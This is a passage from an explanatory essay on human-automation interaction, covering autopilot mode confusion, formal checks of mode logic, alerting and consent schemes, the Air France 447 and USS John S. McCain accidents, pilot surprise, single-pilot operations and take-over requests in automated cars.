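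Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might interfere with other autopilot functions, but they did not report the altitude hold problem in their manual review. Repairing a mode rule can easily replace one surprise with another, and a computer can repeat the whole search after every change. The last repair also shows that a design can be poor even when the models agree. An autopilot that ignores a button may be predictable to a pilot who knows the rule, but crews at Moscow and Nagoya got into trouble because they could not get out of a mode.

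Rushby presented the model as a demonstration and did not know whether it matched the real MD-88 autopilot in every detail. But Riley reports that the basic problem did occur on the closely related MD-80. Pilots would adjust their vertical speed to smooth out a level-off and unintentionally remove the altitude target, which caused a number of altitude deviations when the aircraft first entered service.

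### When no amount of training is enough

A pilot's mental model can also fail because the cockpit does not supply a fact the pilot needs. Rushby tested this by adding a forgetful pilot, whose expectation about capture could flip at any time, and the program found many disagreements. Rushby then added a light that shone exactly when capture was armed, and had the pilot check it before every action. This made the pilot's belief correct after each action, when it matters for predicting what comes next. The result depends on the pilot checking the light every time, which the research on mode displays gives little reason to expect.

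In *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction*, Degani and Heymann focused mainly on the missing information, asking whether the user's knowledge and the display together are enough for a particular task. A user can be unaware of many of a machine's details and still operate it correctly, but if the difference between two outcomes matters to the task, the user needs some way to tell which will occur.

Their example was an autopilot with a similar capture mode. Suppose an aircraft is climbing from 5,000 to 9,000 feet and the autopilot begins its level-off curve at 7,000. At 8,500 feet a controller tells the crew to go back down. If the crew set 8,000 feet, the aircraft descends to 8,000 and levels off. If they set 6,000 feet, it keeps climbing indefinitely.

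The difference depends on where the level-off began. The autopilot accepts a new altitude above that point, but an altitude below it cancels the capture and leaves the aircraft climbing at its current rate. Rushby's analysis of an autopilot with a similar capture mode helps explain this. In vertical speed mode, a climb has a limit only if the selected altitude is above the aircraft, and 6,000 feet is below an aircraft climbing through 8,500.

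Degani and Heymann quote a report from a crew who experienced this behaviour in flight. They were climbing to 27,000 feet and had reached 26,500 when a controller told them to descend to 24,000. The first officer set the new altitude, but the autopilot was already levelling off, and the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet a minute. Neither pilot noticed until the controller asked for their altitude. They were then at 28,500 feet, 4,500 feet above their clearance.

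According to Degani and Heymann, pilots did not know the rule because neither the manual nor their training mentioned it. Teaching it would not have been enough, because the altitude at which the level-off begins varies with the climb and the cockpit never displayed it. To learn that altitude, a pilot would have had to notice the automatic mode change as it happened, read the moving altitude scale at that instant, and remember the number. The designers would have to show that number, show whether the aircraft would capture the new altitude, or change the autopilot.

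This conclusion is stronger than what Rushby's method gives by itself. Better training might remove a disagreement between an autopilot and one assumed mental model of it. But even a perfectly trained pilot has to guess if the display omits a fact that determines whether the aircraft will climb or descend.

The same thing can happen with much simpler machines. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) analyses an incident in which Degani had set a car's cruise control to 40 miles an hour in the rain. When the traffic sped up, Degani pressed the accelerator and drove at about 60 for some ten miles, forgetting that the cruise control was still engaged. On the exit road, Degani lifted off the pedal to slow down. Just below 40, the cruise control took over again, and the car sped into an empty intersection. The switches were in the same position whether the system was only on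 or ready to take over, so even a driver who understood it completely could not tell from the controls whether it would take over.

Andre and Degani count this as a design fault because they require the display to be sufficient without any memory of earlier actions. That standard is demanding, since a driver who remembered setting the speed would have known what to expect, but it seems reasonable when ten miles can pass between an instruction and its effect.

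### Where formal checks stop working

Realistic systems are much larger than these examples, but size alone does not rule out formal checks. According to Rushby, engineers in other fields routinely searched tens of millions of states. Rosenkrans describes work by NASA's Langley Research Center and the avionics manufacturer Rockwell Collins on a simplified model of a regional jet's flight guidance system. Even a partial analysis found hidden modes, pilot inputs that the system ignored, unintended side effects and surprising ways of entering and leaving unusual modes.

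The method needs a finite list of states. An altitude or a speed can take too many values to search one by one, so Rushby replaced them with simple events such as "near the altitude" and "at the altitude". These events are enough to analyze a missed level-off, but not to predict how much speed an aircraft will lose before the crew notice. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby later combined model checking with a simulation that could represent both continuous and discrete changes, in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (2013).

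Deciding what the pilot believes is harder. Nobody can observe a pilot's mental model directly, and the program checks only the model that the analyst writes down. Rushby thought plausible models would be enough, because the aim is to find bad designs, not to explain any individual pilot. An analyst could turn the training manual into a state machine and compare it with the aircraft. The MD-11's manual left out more than half the rules, so that comparison would presumably have found many mismatches.

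Even a correct list of disagreements does not show how often each will occur or how much harm it will do. The search treats a sequence that happens on every flight the same as one that happens once in a decade. Rushby acknowledged that the method also cannot detect when a pilot has the right mental model but is too busy to use it.

Learned systems make the first requirement harder to meet. A neural network that flies a drone has no designer's list of modes, and its behaviour may change gradually with its input rather than at a specified limit. An analyst could divide the behaviour into categories, but the search would then prove properties of those categories, which might not match what the network does.

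Yet designers usually surround a learned component with ordinary software, and much of the confusion about roles arises there. Even if the invented bridge drone's AI pilot were a neural network, the drone could still switch between its three states by written rules. A program could search those rules for a sequence of events that leaves the operator wrong about which state the drone is in. It could also check an AI agent's permission settings for a sequence that leaves the agent free to delete files while the user thinks it has to ask. Such a check would cover the agent's permissions but would not predict how the agent will use them.

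### Signals that pilots notice

Formal analysis can establish that the necessary information is on the display, but pilots still have to take it in. On the Boeing displays of the time, a green box appeared temporarily around a mode label when the mode changed, but Boeing's research found that pilots missed 30 to 40% of these changes. Rosenkrans also mentions a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers caused vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. Eleven of the twelve pilots deviated significantly from their intended path, even though the display showed every change normally.

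A 2007 eye-tracking study helped to explain why. Twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a difficult one-hour scenario in a full simulator. They watched the basic flight information much more than the mode display, often did not check that a mode they had selected was active, and often missed automatic mode changes. Focusing on the basic information is sensible most of the time because it shows what the aircraft is doing now, but the mode display matters for knowing what the aircraft will do next.

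Sometimes the pilots looked at the mode label but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* cites this study, by Sarter and colleagues, as evidence that looking at an indication does not guarantee understanding it. It adds that people can be aware of something they have not looked at directly. Eye tracking is therefore better at showing that pilots neglect a display than that they understand it. The findings also suggest that a more noticeable signal can solve only part of the problem, because a pilot who sees a label but misreads its consequences needs a clearer label or a better mental model.

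Sarter's *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* describes two experiments her group ran on the part of the problem that a signal could solve. Flight instructors flew a desktop simulator of a modern airliner while doing tasks of varying difficulty. They also had to report mode changes they had not commanded and other events, such as nearby traffic.

In the touch experiment, which Sarter and Aaron Sklar published in 1999, some pilots wore a small vibrating device on the wrist. Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) gives the main figures. A third of the 21 instructors received the usual visual signals, a third received only vibrations, and a third received both. The visual group noticed 83% of the mode changes, while the other two groups noticed nearly all of them. The pilots with vibrations also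 responded about a second faster to most events, and in one case they took about two seconds instead of five.

The advantage was greatest when the pilots were busiest. Detection by touch stayed nearly perfect while pilots managed the automation, their most demanding task. The vibrations also did not make pilots worse at following the flight path or spotting traffic.

Nikolic and Sarter (2001), in *Peripheral visual feedback*, tested whether signals at the edge of vision could do the same job. One group had a more conspicuous version of the existing mode display, and another had a coloured strip across the bottom of both monitors. Both groups did better than a group with the ordinary display, again without harming the other tasks, but they still missed a considerable number of changes. A follow-up experiment found that signals at the edge of vision are much easier to miss against a moving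 background of similar colours, much like that in a modern cockpit.

Pilots sometimes missed a vibration when the arm wearing the device was busy with the controls, and the vibration of a real cockpit could mask the signal. Touch also can't carry much information. The experimenters used the inside and outside of the wrist to signal two kinds of mode change, and pilots misidentified 7 of 168 signals (about 4%), compared with 1 of 576 when the signals were colours at the edge of vision. An airliner with some 25 modes has too many to give each its own place on the wrist, so a vibration is probably best used as a prompt to look at the mode display.

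The experiments are encouraging, but the pilots knew that detecting mode changes was part of their job. That may be why the visual group's 83% was well above the 60 to 70% implied by Boeing's research. Mode changes are routine on an ordinary flight, and a pilot who feels a vibration for every one may learn to ignore it. Each group also had only seven pilots, although the gap between the groups is large and widens under pressure, so it is unlikely to be only chance.

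A signal could help pilots decide whether to interrupt what they are doing. Sarter describes alarms that indicate whether a failure is possible, probable or certain, which help busy operators more than on-or-off alarms do. These experiments did not produce a similar scheme for mode changes, but the idea seems useful because a change that will make the aircraft miss its assigned altitude deserves more attention than one the crew selected a moment ago.

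Regulators chose a more conservative approach. In 2006 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in coordination with its European counterpart, amended its rule on flight guidance systems for the first time since 1964. In its guidance, the FAA asked manufacturers to draw attention to a newly active mode, for example by boxing and flashing the label for about ten seconds. This may have been only a modest improvement, since Boeing's pilots were already missing changes marked with a green box.

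For the controls themselves, the guidance advised designers to consider errors that pilots had made before, such as confusing two knobs of the same shape, or using one switch to enter different kinds of target. The A320 at Strasbourg had one control for different kinds of target. The guidance also suggested an audible alert when an autopilot is holding a sustained correction, perhaps because ice has built up on the wings, so that the pilot can take over before it disconnects. Some specialists call this "bark before bite". Norman had called for similar feedback in 1990.

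### Asking before acting

A signal indicates a change that has already happened. Under management by consent, the system must propose the change and wait for the person to agree. Under management by exception, it may go ahead unless the person objects.

The difference matters most when the pilot does nothing. If a distracted pilot ignores a proposed change, it is blocked under management by consent but goes ahead under management by exception. Consent is therefore safer when an unwanted action would do more harm than a delay, and exception is safer when the reverse is true. Exception also creates less work, but it treats silence as agreement, and pilots who miss a third of mode changes are often silent without having agreed.

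Consent has its own weakness, because people can agree to a proposal without understanding it. Olson and Sarter tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots in *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (2001). Each pilot flew eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control, and every descent contained a conflict that should have made the pilot reject or correct the automation's proposal.

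Some of these were goal conflicts, in which an instruction contained incompatible aims. Others were implementation conflicts, in which the automation carried out the instruction inappropriately. In *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, Olson and Sarter (1999) also varied the time pressure, whether the information appeared as text or graphics, and the handling of instructions that arrived by digital data link.

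Pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so did not stop the automation. They were particularly bad at detecting implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected. In a hypothetical case, a controller asks for a lower altitude and the computer proposes a descent that also changes the speed. Because people check a proposal against what was requested, the pilot may confirm the altitude and never look for the speed change.

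Olson and Sarter attribute the failures to poor feedback from the automation and to the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. Sarter and Woods had given much the same causes for mode confusion in 1993. Requiring consent does not avoid the original problem, because a pilot who understands a mode too poorly to notice a surprising change may also be unable to recognize when to refuse one.

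Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, adds that trust affected detection. Pilots with high trust in air traffic control did worse, presumably because they had less reason to question an instruction. More surprisingly, pilots with low trust in the automation also did worse, perhaps because they used it less and so knew less about how it normally behaved. If so, telling people to be suspicious of a system will not make them good at supervising it.

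These experiments did not compare management by consent with management by exception, so they do not establish which catches more errors. Under management by exception, pilots would have faced the same conflicts with the same displays, and would have had less reason to check those displays. The findings suggest that requiring consent does not guarantee that pilots will catch errors, but they give less support to the idea that management by exception works better.

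Every request for consent is also an interruption. Sarter describes an experiment by Daniel McFarlane that compared different ways of interrupting people. When people had to respond immediately, they dealt with the interruption promptly but made more mistakes in the task they had been doing. When they could choose when to respond, they did better at continuous tasks but sometimes left the interruption too long. A consent request during a busy approach, when many of the mode changes occur, risks the same mistakes and delays.

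Frequent requests are also likely to weaken the check. After a pilot has approved a hundred correct proposals, reading the next one carefully will seem like wasted effort, and approval can become a reflex. The system then has the delays of management by consent and little more protection than management by exception. Approval prompts in coding agents carry a similar risk. It would make sense to require consent only for rare and serious changes, and to state every effect of each change, including those nobody requested.

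### Handing over aloud

Pilots already had a better way of transferring control between themselves, a three-step spoken exchange that flight instructors teach. The pilot who is flying says, "You have the flight controls." The other pilot takes hold of them and answers, "I have the flight controls." The first pilot then repeats, "You have the flight controls," and lets go. Both usually look to check who is holding the controls.

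The second pilot's answer lets the first know that someone has accepted the aircraft, and the third step lets the second know that the first has heard the answer. The first pilot keeps flying until then, so if the second is distracted and does not reply, the first is still in control. If something goes wrong later in the exchange, both pilots will probably hold the controls for a moment, which is much safer than neither holding them.

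A hand-off from an autopilot is usually less complete than the three-step exchange between two pilots, who must acknowledge the transfer before it is finished. The Interflug crew over Moscow, for example, did not notice when their autopilot disconnected. A warning tone covers only the first step, because the autopilot disconnects whether or not anyone has understood.

The exchange settles who is flying, but not which mode the automation is in. To help crews keep track of the mode, the Flight Safety Foundation recommended that they call out every mode change and compare the altitude they had entered with the one on the main display. The Air Transport Association of America, an airline trade group, recommended that pilots scan the mode display deliberately, and not only after selecting something. A spoken call can correct the other pilot's belief about the mode and gives them a chance to object.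 But one of the pilots has to notice the change first, and two busy pilots with the same display can easily both miss it.

Designers could build the three steps into an automated system by making it keep control until the person acknowledges the hand-off and shows they are ready. This works only while the automation can still do the job. An autopilot that has lost the speed measurements it needs cannot keep flying the aircraft while it waits for the pilot to respond.

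## When control returns suddenly in an emergency

When an autopilot loses its speed measurements, it returns control to a pilot who may have lost them too. A person in a planned hand-off takes over a working machine with working instruments, but in an unplanned one, the fault that stopped the automation often also corrupts the information the person needs, sets off several alarms at once and changes how the machine responds to its controls. Bainbridge pointed out that designers tend to leave people to handle these conditions.

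### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Searchers took almost two years to recover the flight recorders, which the French accident investigators, the BEA, used to reconstruct the last minutes of the flight.

One role transition had already gone slightly wrong. Before leaving the cockpit to rest at about 02:00, the captain had implicitly chosen the co-pilot flying from the right seat as relief captain. The captain made this choice before the other co-pilot, who had more than five times as many hours on this type of aircraft, woke up and joined them. Once the trouble began, leadership passed to the more experienced pilot without either co-pilot saying so.

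At 02:10:05, after ice crystals had blocked the airspeed probes, the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The pilot in the right seat said, "I have the controls," and the other pilot acknowledged it. Both knew who was flying, but they did not know why the autopilot had disconnected and probably had not noticed that the flight-control law had changed.

An Airbus's computers turn the pilot's sidestick movements into movements of the aircraft according to a set of rules called a flight-control law. Under normal law, the computers stop the pilot from raising the nose so far that the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. Without reliable airspeeds, the computers switched to alternate law, which changed how the aircraft responded in roll and lacked this stall protection, so a pull on the stick that was safe under normal law could now cause a stall.

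The aircraft rolled 8.4 degrees to the right within two seconds, and the flying pilot pushed the stick left and pulled it back, much too hard for that altitude. The speed on the left-hand display had dropped from about 275 knots to 60. A screen listed one fault after another, but no message identified the airspeeds as unreliable. It showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which could suggest that flying too fast was the main danger.

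Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the other pilot said, "we've lost the speeds," and then mentioned alternate law. That pilot soon noticed that the aircraft was climbing and asked several times for a descent. The flying pilot lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. The other pilot then switched the flying pilot's display to a different source of speed data. The switch was sensible, but it prolonged the loss of speed data because the original source was about to recover.

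The flight director's steering bars had vanished along with the airspeed readings. When the bars returned, the vertical mode had changed to vertical speed, with a target climb of 1,400 feet a minute, and neither pilot called out the change. The BEA thinks the pilot flying probably tried to follow the bars, perhaps believing they would keep the aircraft at its cruising altitude. If so, the emergency included an ordinary case of mode confusion, much like those that pilots had described to Sarter and Woods.

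At 02:10:51 the stall warning began to sound continuously. The flying pilot selected maximum thrust and kept raising the nose, and neither pilot mentioned the warning. The BEA suggests several reasons. An alert for leaving the assigned altitude had sounded for 34 of the previous 46 seconds, and two brief stall warnings just after the disconnection may have seemed false. The flying pilot may also have thought that the aircraft was going too fast, or that it could not stall, which would have been true in normal law.

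The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall. At 02:11:37 the pilot on the left announced that he was taking over the controls, and the pilot on the right took them back almost immediately without a word.

The captain returned five seconds later, just over a minute and a half after the disconnection. The aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute but was still at around 35,000 feet, close to where the captain had left it. The measured speeds had just become invalid again, which silenced the stall warning, and holding the nose up kept it silent. When the flying pilot later lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the speeds became valid and the warning restarted. The recordings stop at 02:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

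The flight recorders captured the pilots' stick movements to the second but not their beliefs, so much of the explanation is conjecture, and the BEA presents it that way. Its comparison with earlier losses of airspeed readings is firmer evidence. Almost all the crews who heard a stall warning in those incidents also found it surprising and irrelevant, and none of the crews who lost their readings in cruise carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed, so these reactions were evidently not peculiar to these two pilots. But the other crews landed safely, which suggests that the prolonged climb mattered more than the missed procedure.

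### The USS John S. McCain

A crew can face much the same confusion when nothing has broken. On 21 August 2017 the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain turned into the path of the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait. The collision killed ten of the destroyer's sailors. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), Singapore's official account, gives the times. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) summarises the board's findings.

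The destroyer's crew could steer from several places, including the helm and lee helm, which were neighbouring consoles on the bridge, and a compartment at the stern called aft steering. *NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S McCain Collision* (The Maritime Executive, 2019) explains that moving control between stations normally required two people. In backup manual mode, any station could take the steering without the other's agreement. According to gCaptain, the captain distrusted the year-old system after many false alarms and often ordered this simpler mode for delicate work. The captain ordered it at about 04:36 that morning to avoid trouble with the automation, but the change also removed a form of management by consent.

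| Time | What happened | Station with steering control |
|---|---|---|
| About 05:20 | The helmsman is struggling to steer and adjust the speed together. On the captain's order, the crew start moving the throttles to the lee helm. | Helm |
| 05:20:40 | The steering moves to the lee helm as well, by mistake. | Lee helm |
| About 05:21 | The helmsman reports a loss of steering. | Lee helm |
| 05:22:05 | The captain orders 10 knots. Only the left-hand engine slows. | Lee helm |
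| About 05:23 | Aft steering takes control. | Aft steering |
| 05:23:15 | The helmsman takes it back. | Helm |
| Moments later | Aft steering takes control again and tests the rudder by turning it 33 degrees left. | Aft steering |
| 05:23:58 | The tanker strikes the destroyer's left side. | Aft steering |

The Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* adds that the helmsman had been holding 1 to 4 degrees of right rudder against the current. After the transfer, nobody was applying that rudder, and the ship began to turn left. The helmsman's wheel no longer had any effect. A wheel feels the same whether the steering has failed or has moved to the next console, and nobody on the bridge checked which had happened.

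The transfer had also separated the throttles, which were normally "ganged" so that moving one moved both. When the lee helmsman slowed only the left propeller, the right one made the ship turn faster, and the rudder test then added to the turn. According to the NTSB findings in PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision*, pressing one emergency override button at the console would have restored steering and probably prevented the collision.

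The Navy mainly blamed "complacency, over-confidence and lack of procedural compliance", as quoted in gCaptain's *U.S. Navy Releases Report on Preventable USS Fitzgerald and USS John S*. The NTSB put more weight on the Navy's poor oversight, training and procedures. The NTSB's account is more convincing, because the written procedures on the bridge did not describe how to transfer control between stations, and several of the sailors had come from a ship with a different steering system. The investigators also found that the watch was badly fatigued and that the touch-screen design made the errors more likely.

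The NTSB recommended that such destroyers use the computer-assisted steering modes except in an emergency. This would keep the safeguard against one-sided transfers of control during ordinary operations, including in crowded waters. It would not help a crew who switch to backup manual because they think they are in an emergency, so the recommendations for better training and written transfer procedures matter too.

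### Startle and surprise

Startle and surprise are different processes, though accident reports often use the words interchangeably. Startle is a fast bodily reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a thunderclap, and it can happen even when the pilot expects the sound. Vlaskamp (2026) defines surprise as an emotional and cognitive response to a mismatch between what someone expects and what they perceive. An instrument reading that makes no sense can surprise a pilot without startling them.

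Researchers can produce startle and surprise separately. In *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen (2026) had 26 pilots each fly eight scenarios in a moving simulator. The scenarios used sudden, loud or immediately threatening events to cause startle, and rare, unfamiliar or hard-to-explain events to cause surprise.

Startle usually passes quickly, though stress can continue if the threat does. Surprise lasts until the person has worked out what is going on. In *Keep Calm and Reframe*, Landman, Groen and colleagues describe working this out as replacing one mental "frame", or understanding of the situation, with another. Stress makes replacing the frame harder, and people under stress may look for evidence that supports their existing one. They may then act by reflex.

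This distinction helps explain the pilot's actions on Air France 447. The BEA found that startle could fairly easily explain the first hard pull on the stick, but not the continued pulling. A failure to reframe explains that better, though this remains a guess about that pilot. A pilot who believed the aircraft was too fast could have taken the noise, the shaking and even a trend arrow on the speed display as confirmation.

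In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman and colleagues had airline pilots recover from both expected and unexpected stalls in a simulator. The same pilots had more trouble following the recovery procedure when the stall surprised them, even though they knew the procedure. This resembles the inert knowledge that Sarter and Woods had found.

Regulations require standardised, and therefore fairly predictable, scenarios for pilots' periodic checks, and airlines may train for those checks with similar exercises. The resulting skills can be "brittle", working in the test but not in an unfamiliar situation. Landman (2018) trained one group of pilots with unpredictable, varied problems and another with predictable ones. The first group was better prepared for an unexpected problem afterwards. This is useful evidence for changing how airlines train,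 but it came from a simulator test soon after the training, and an airline pilot may go years before facing a real emergency.

The same researchers also taught pilots a routine for the first moments after a surprise, with the mnemonic COOL (calm down, observe, outline, lead). These pilots made better decisions than a control group, but their immediate actions were somewhat worse. A routine that makes people pause seems well suited to a confusing fault that leaves time to think, but less suited to a stall, where the pilot needs to lower the nose within seconds.

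Reacting better to surprise doesn't help pilots much if they are out of practice at flying by hand. The BEA blamed part of the excessive stick movement on a lack of practical training in hand flying at high altitude. In the United States, the FAA's 2022 advisory guidance on flightpath management treats hand flying, use of the automation and monitoring as parts of one skill, and encourages airlines to give pilots regular practice at all of them. Airlines face a trade-off between safety and realism, however, because the safest times to practise hand flying are quiet ones, which are very different from the emergency on Air France 447.

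### Does more automation make recovery worse?

If people lose practice and awareness as machines do more, each addition to the automation should make failures harder to handle. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* by combining data from 18 experiments. They ranked each system by its degree of automation, which rises when the machine does more of one stage of a task or takes on a later stage. The stages, in order, are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

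Higher degrees of automation improved performance and, less clearly, reduced workload while the automation worked. They also worsened people's awareness of the situation and their performance when the automation failed. Some researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The harm was most likely when the automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions.

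Designers can use that boundary. A system that points out conflicting airspeeds but leaves the response to the crew should do less harm when it fails than one that selects the response. Johnson (2025) still cites the trade-off as an established result.

Jamieson and Skraaning dispute that the predicted trade-off applies to complex workplaces. They did not find it in experiments with licensed operators in realistic simulated nuclear control rooms. They argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, and that a complex system's behaviour emerges from so many interactions that nobody can predict an operator's performance from a scale of automation. They prefer to derive design principles from observations of realistic work.

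Their objection has some force, because many experiments on levels of automation used simplified tasks, often with students. A nuclear operator has years of training, colleagues and written procedures, any of which might make up for lost awareness. But licensed operators are scarce and realistic experiments are expensive, so studies of them are usually small and can easily miss a real effect. Both sets of results could also be right, since the trade-off may be real for a person working alone on one task and weaker for a well-supported crew.

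Neither accident settles whether people handle a failure worse when more of the task was automated, which is known as the lumberjack effect. Air France 447 looks like an example, but nobody can compare it with the same flight under less automation, and the McCain's crew got into trouble in a mode with fewer automated functions.

A more basic objection is that some concepts in this research may explain nothing. In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that terms such as "complacency" and "loss of situation awareness" are folk models, everyday notions presented as science. They said these terms replace one vague label with another instead of breaking the problem into measurable parts. This makes the explanations hard to disprove and easy to apply to almost anything.

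The NTSB's investigation of the McCain collision found that the bridge team "lost situation awareness" and so did not do enough to avoid the collision. "Lost situation awareness" means little more than that the team did not know what was happening. The finding that a sailor had moved the steering to the next console without the helmsman knowing is much more informative. It also suggests a remedy, which the Navy's word "complacency" does not.

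Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008, defending the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They cited many experiments in which researchers had measured each one separately from the others and from performance. The concepts also lead to different remedies, since an operator with too much to do needs fewer tasks, while one who has lost track of the situation may need a better display.

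The reply works well for experiments, where someone measures awareness before the outcome is known, but less well for accidents, where investigators usually infer the loss of awareness from the accident and then use it to explain the accident. Much of the result from Onnasch and colleagues still holds despite the criticism, because researchers can directly measure how well people perform after a failure without relying on the concept of awareness.

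### One pilot flying while the other sleeps

On long flights, airlines carry extra pilots so that they can take turns resting. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed carrying only two pilots, with one flying alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. A serious fault could then require two abrupt hand-offs, from the autopilot to the lone pilot and from the lone pilot to a colleague who has just woken up.

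Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) assessed this proposal for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*. Their project included a survey of pilots and two simulator experiments in which pilots spent periods of about two and a half hours alone. They concluded that nobody could currently show that the arrangement is as safe as having two pilots on duty.

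One obstacle is sleep inertia, the impaired thinking that follows waking, which can last up to 35 minutes. An airline could forbid the waking pilot to take part in decisions until this passes, but most participants in one experiment had difficulty following such a rule. They thought it especially unrealistic if the person waking was the captain. Some emergencies would not allow the delay. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people can typically act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds, and in that time the sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand the problem and put on an oxygen mask.

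Crews in the simulator handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just broken off a rest period. But the test left out the most difficult moment, when a pilot is woken because of an emergency, since the resting pilot was already in the cockpit when the fire started. Crews also said they found it hard to work as a team again after an interrupted rest.

The pilot left awake may not be very alert either. In 80% of the crews, pilots reported high fatigue while alone, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. A colleague in the next seat would normally notice this and catch mistakes. One pilot handling a medical emergency alone chose the wrong diversion airport, and the error was discovered only when the other pilot returned.

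Pilots who expected the emergency to become demanding and called their colleague early had a lower workload than those who waited. Calling early also gives the lone pilot time to explain the situation. When the captain of Air France 447 returned to the cockpit, his two colleagues could tell him only that they had lost control and had tried everything.

AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that the agency wants more research and new technology before it goes any further. The pilots' federation IFALPA argues that automation cannot make up for the missing pilot without compromising safety. Rutten and colleagues support the weaker claim that the planned equipment's safety was unproven. The manufacturers had not given them details of that equipment, so they could not conclude that no equipment would ever be good enough.

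### Taking over a ship from the shore

On autonomous ships, the person who takes over is no longer on board. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies of these ships and describes two ways of operating them. In remote supervision, an operator on shore monitors the ship and intervenes only when necessary. In remote control, the operator steers it in real time. Some supervisors decide when to take over, while others stay on standby until the ship's software prompts them.

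Zhang and colleagues find that unsafe human actions are concentrated in hand-overs and emergencies. They mapped how the work is organised and where it could go wrong rather than counting accidents, so their finding shows where trouble could arise but not how often it will happen.

People often have more time to take over a ship than a car, where a driver may have only seconds. The McCain's crew had about three minutes, but did not use them well. An operator on shore cannot feel the ship vibrate or begin to turn, and depends on a data link that a serious fault on board might interrupt. A shore control centre also adds another place to steer from, and the McCain's crew lost track of which station had control even though all their stations were on one ship.

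Zhang and colleagues propose displays that estimate the operator's mental state and adjust how much they explain, so that an operator taking over in a hurry sees only what matters most. This might prevent a flood of messages like the one the Air France crew faced. But a display that automatically changes what it shows also has modes, and an operator who sees no warning would need to know whether the ship is safe or the display has left the warning out.

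## Take-over requests and mode confusion in cars

Airline pilots train on a specific type of aircraft and return to the simulator for regular checks. A driver can buy a car that steers itself and be on a motorway within an hour, without reading the manual. These cars therefore expose people with no training in automation to the mode confusion and automation surprise already known from cockpits. Drivers also have only seconds to respond in some situations, while the pilots of a cruising airliner often have minutes.

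SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts automated cars into levels. At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road all the time and deal with whatever the car misses. At Level 3, or conditional automation, the driver may look away and do something else, but must take over when the car issues a take-over request, usually a sound and an icon.

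A Level 3 car has to detect its limits early enough to give the driver time to take over, whereas a Level 2 car may reach a limit without issuing a take-over request, because the driver is supposed to be supervising already.

The two levels can feel almost identical to the driver. The car stays in its lane and keeps its distance in both, and they differ mainly in what the driver has to do. Hands-free Level 2 systems make the levels even harder to tell apart, since drivers may let go of the wheel but must keep watching the road. A driver can see exactly what such a car is doing and still misunderstand what they are responsible for.

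### From the signal to steady steering

A take-over starts when the driver notices the take-over request. The driver then looks up, takes hold of the wheel, works out what is happening, chooses whether to brake or steer, and acts. Regaining steady control takes longer. The steps can overlap, and a frightened driver may brake before working out what is happening.

In *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues timed some of these steps in a BMW driving simulator. The car drove itself along a three-lane motorway at up to 120 km/h while the driver did a visual task on a screen. The experimenters told drivers the automation was flawless and needed no monitoring. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved aside, revealing an accident in the lane. At the same moment, the car asked the driver to take over, five or seven seconds before it would hit the wreckage. A comparison group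 drove the same road by hand and got no warning sound.

The analysis covered 28 drivers with automation and 13 without. Gold and Bengler (2014) timed drivers' first look and first touch of the wheel for the same two warning times.

| Average | 5-second warning | 7-second warning |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the road | 0.7 s | 0.9 s |
| Hands on the wheel | 1.5 s | 1.8 s |
| First deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
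| First deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Peak acceleration after automation | 6.81 m/s² | 5.67 m/s² |
| Peak acceleration when driving by hand | 2.89 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |

Acceleration here includes braking and cornering, so a high figure means a violent manoeuvre. Drivers given seven seconds instead of five reacted later, and used about half of the extra time before they first braked. They still manoeuvred more violently than manual drivers who had five seconds. Only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The experimenters kept the next lane empty, but on a real road some of these drivers could have hit another car.

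The drivers were all BMW employees, with an average age of about 28, and the groups were small. The difference in acceleration between the five-second and seven-second groups could easily be due to chance. The gap between automated and manual driving is more convincing, because it appeared at both warning times. A seven-second warning was better than a five-second one in several respects, but the experiment does not show that seven seconds is enough.

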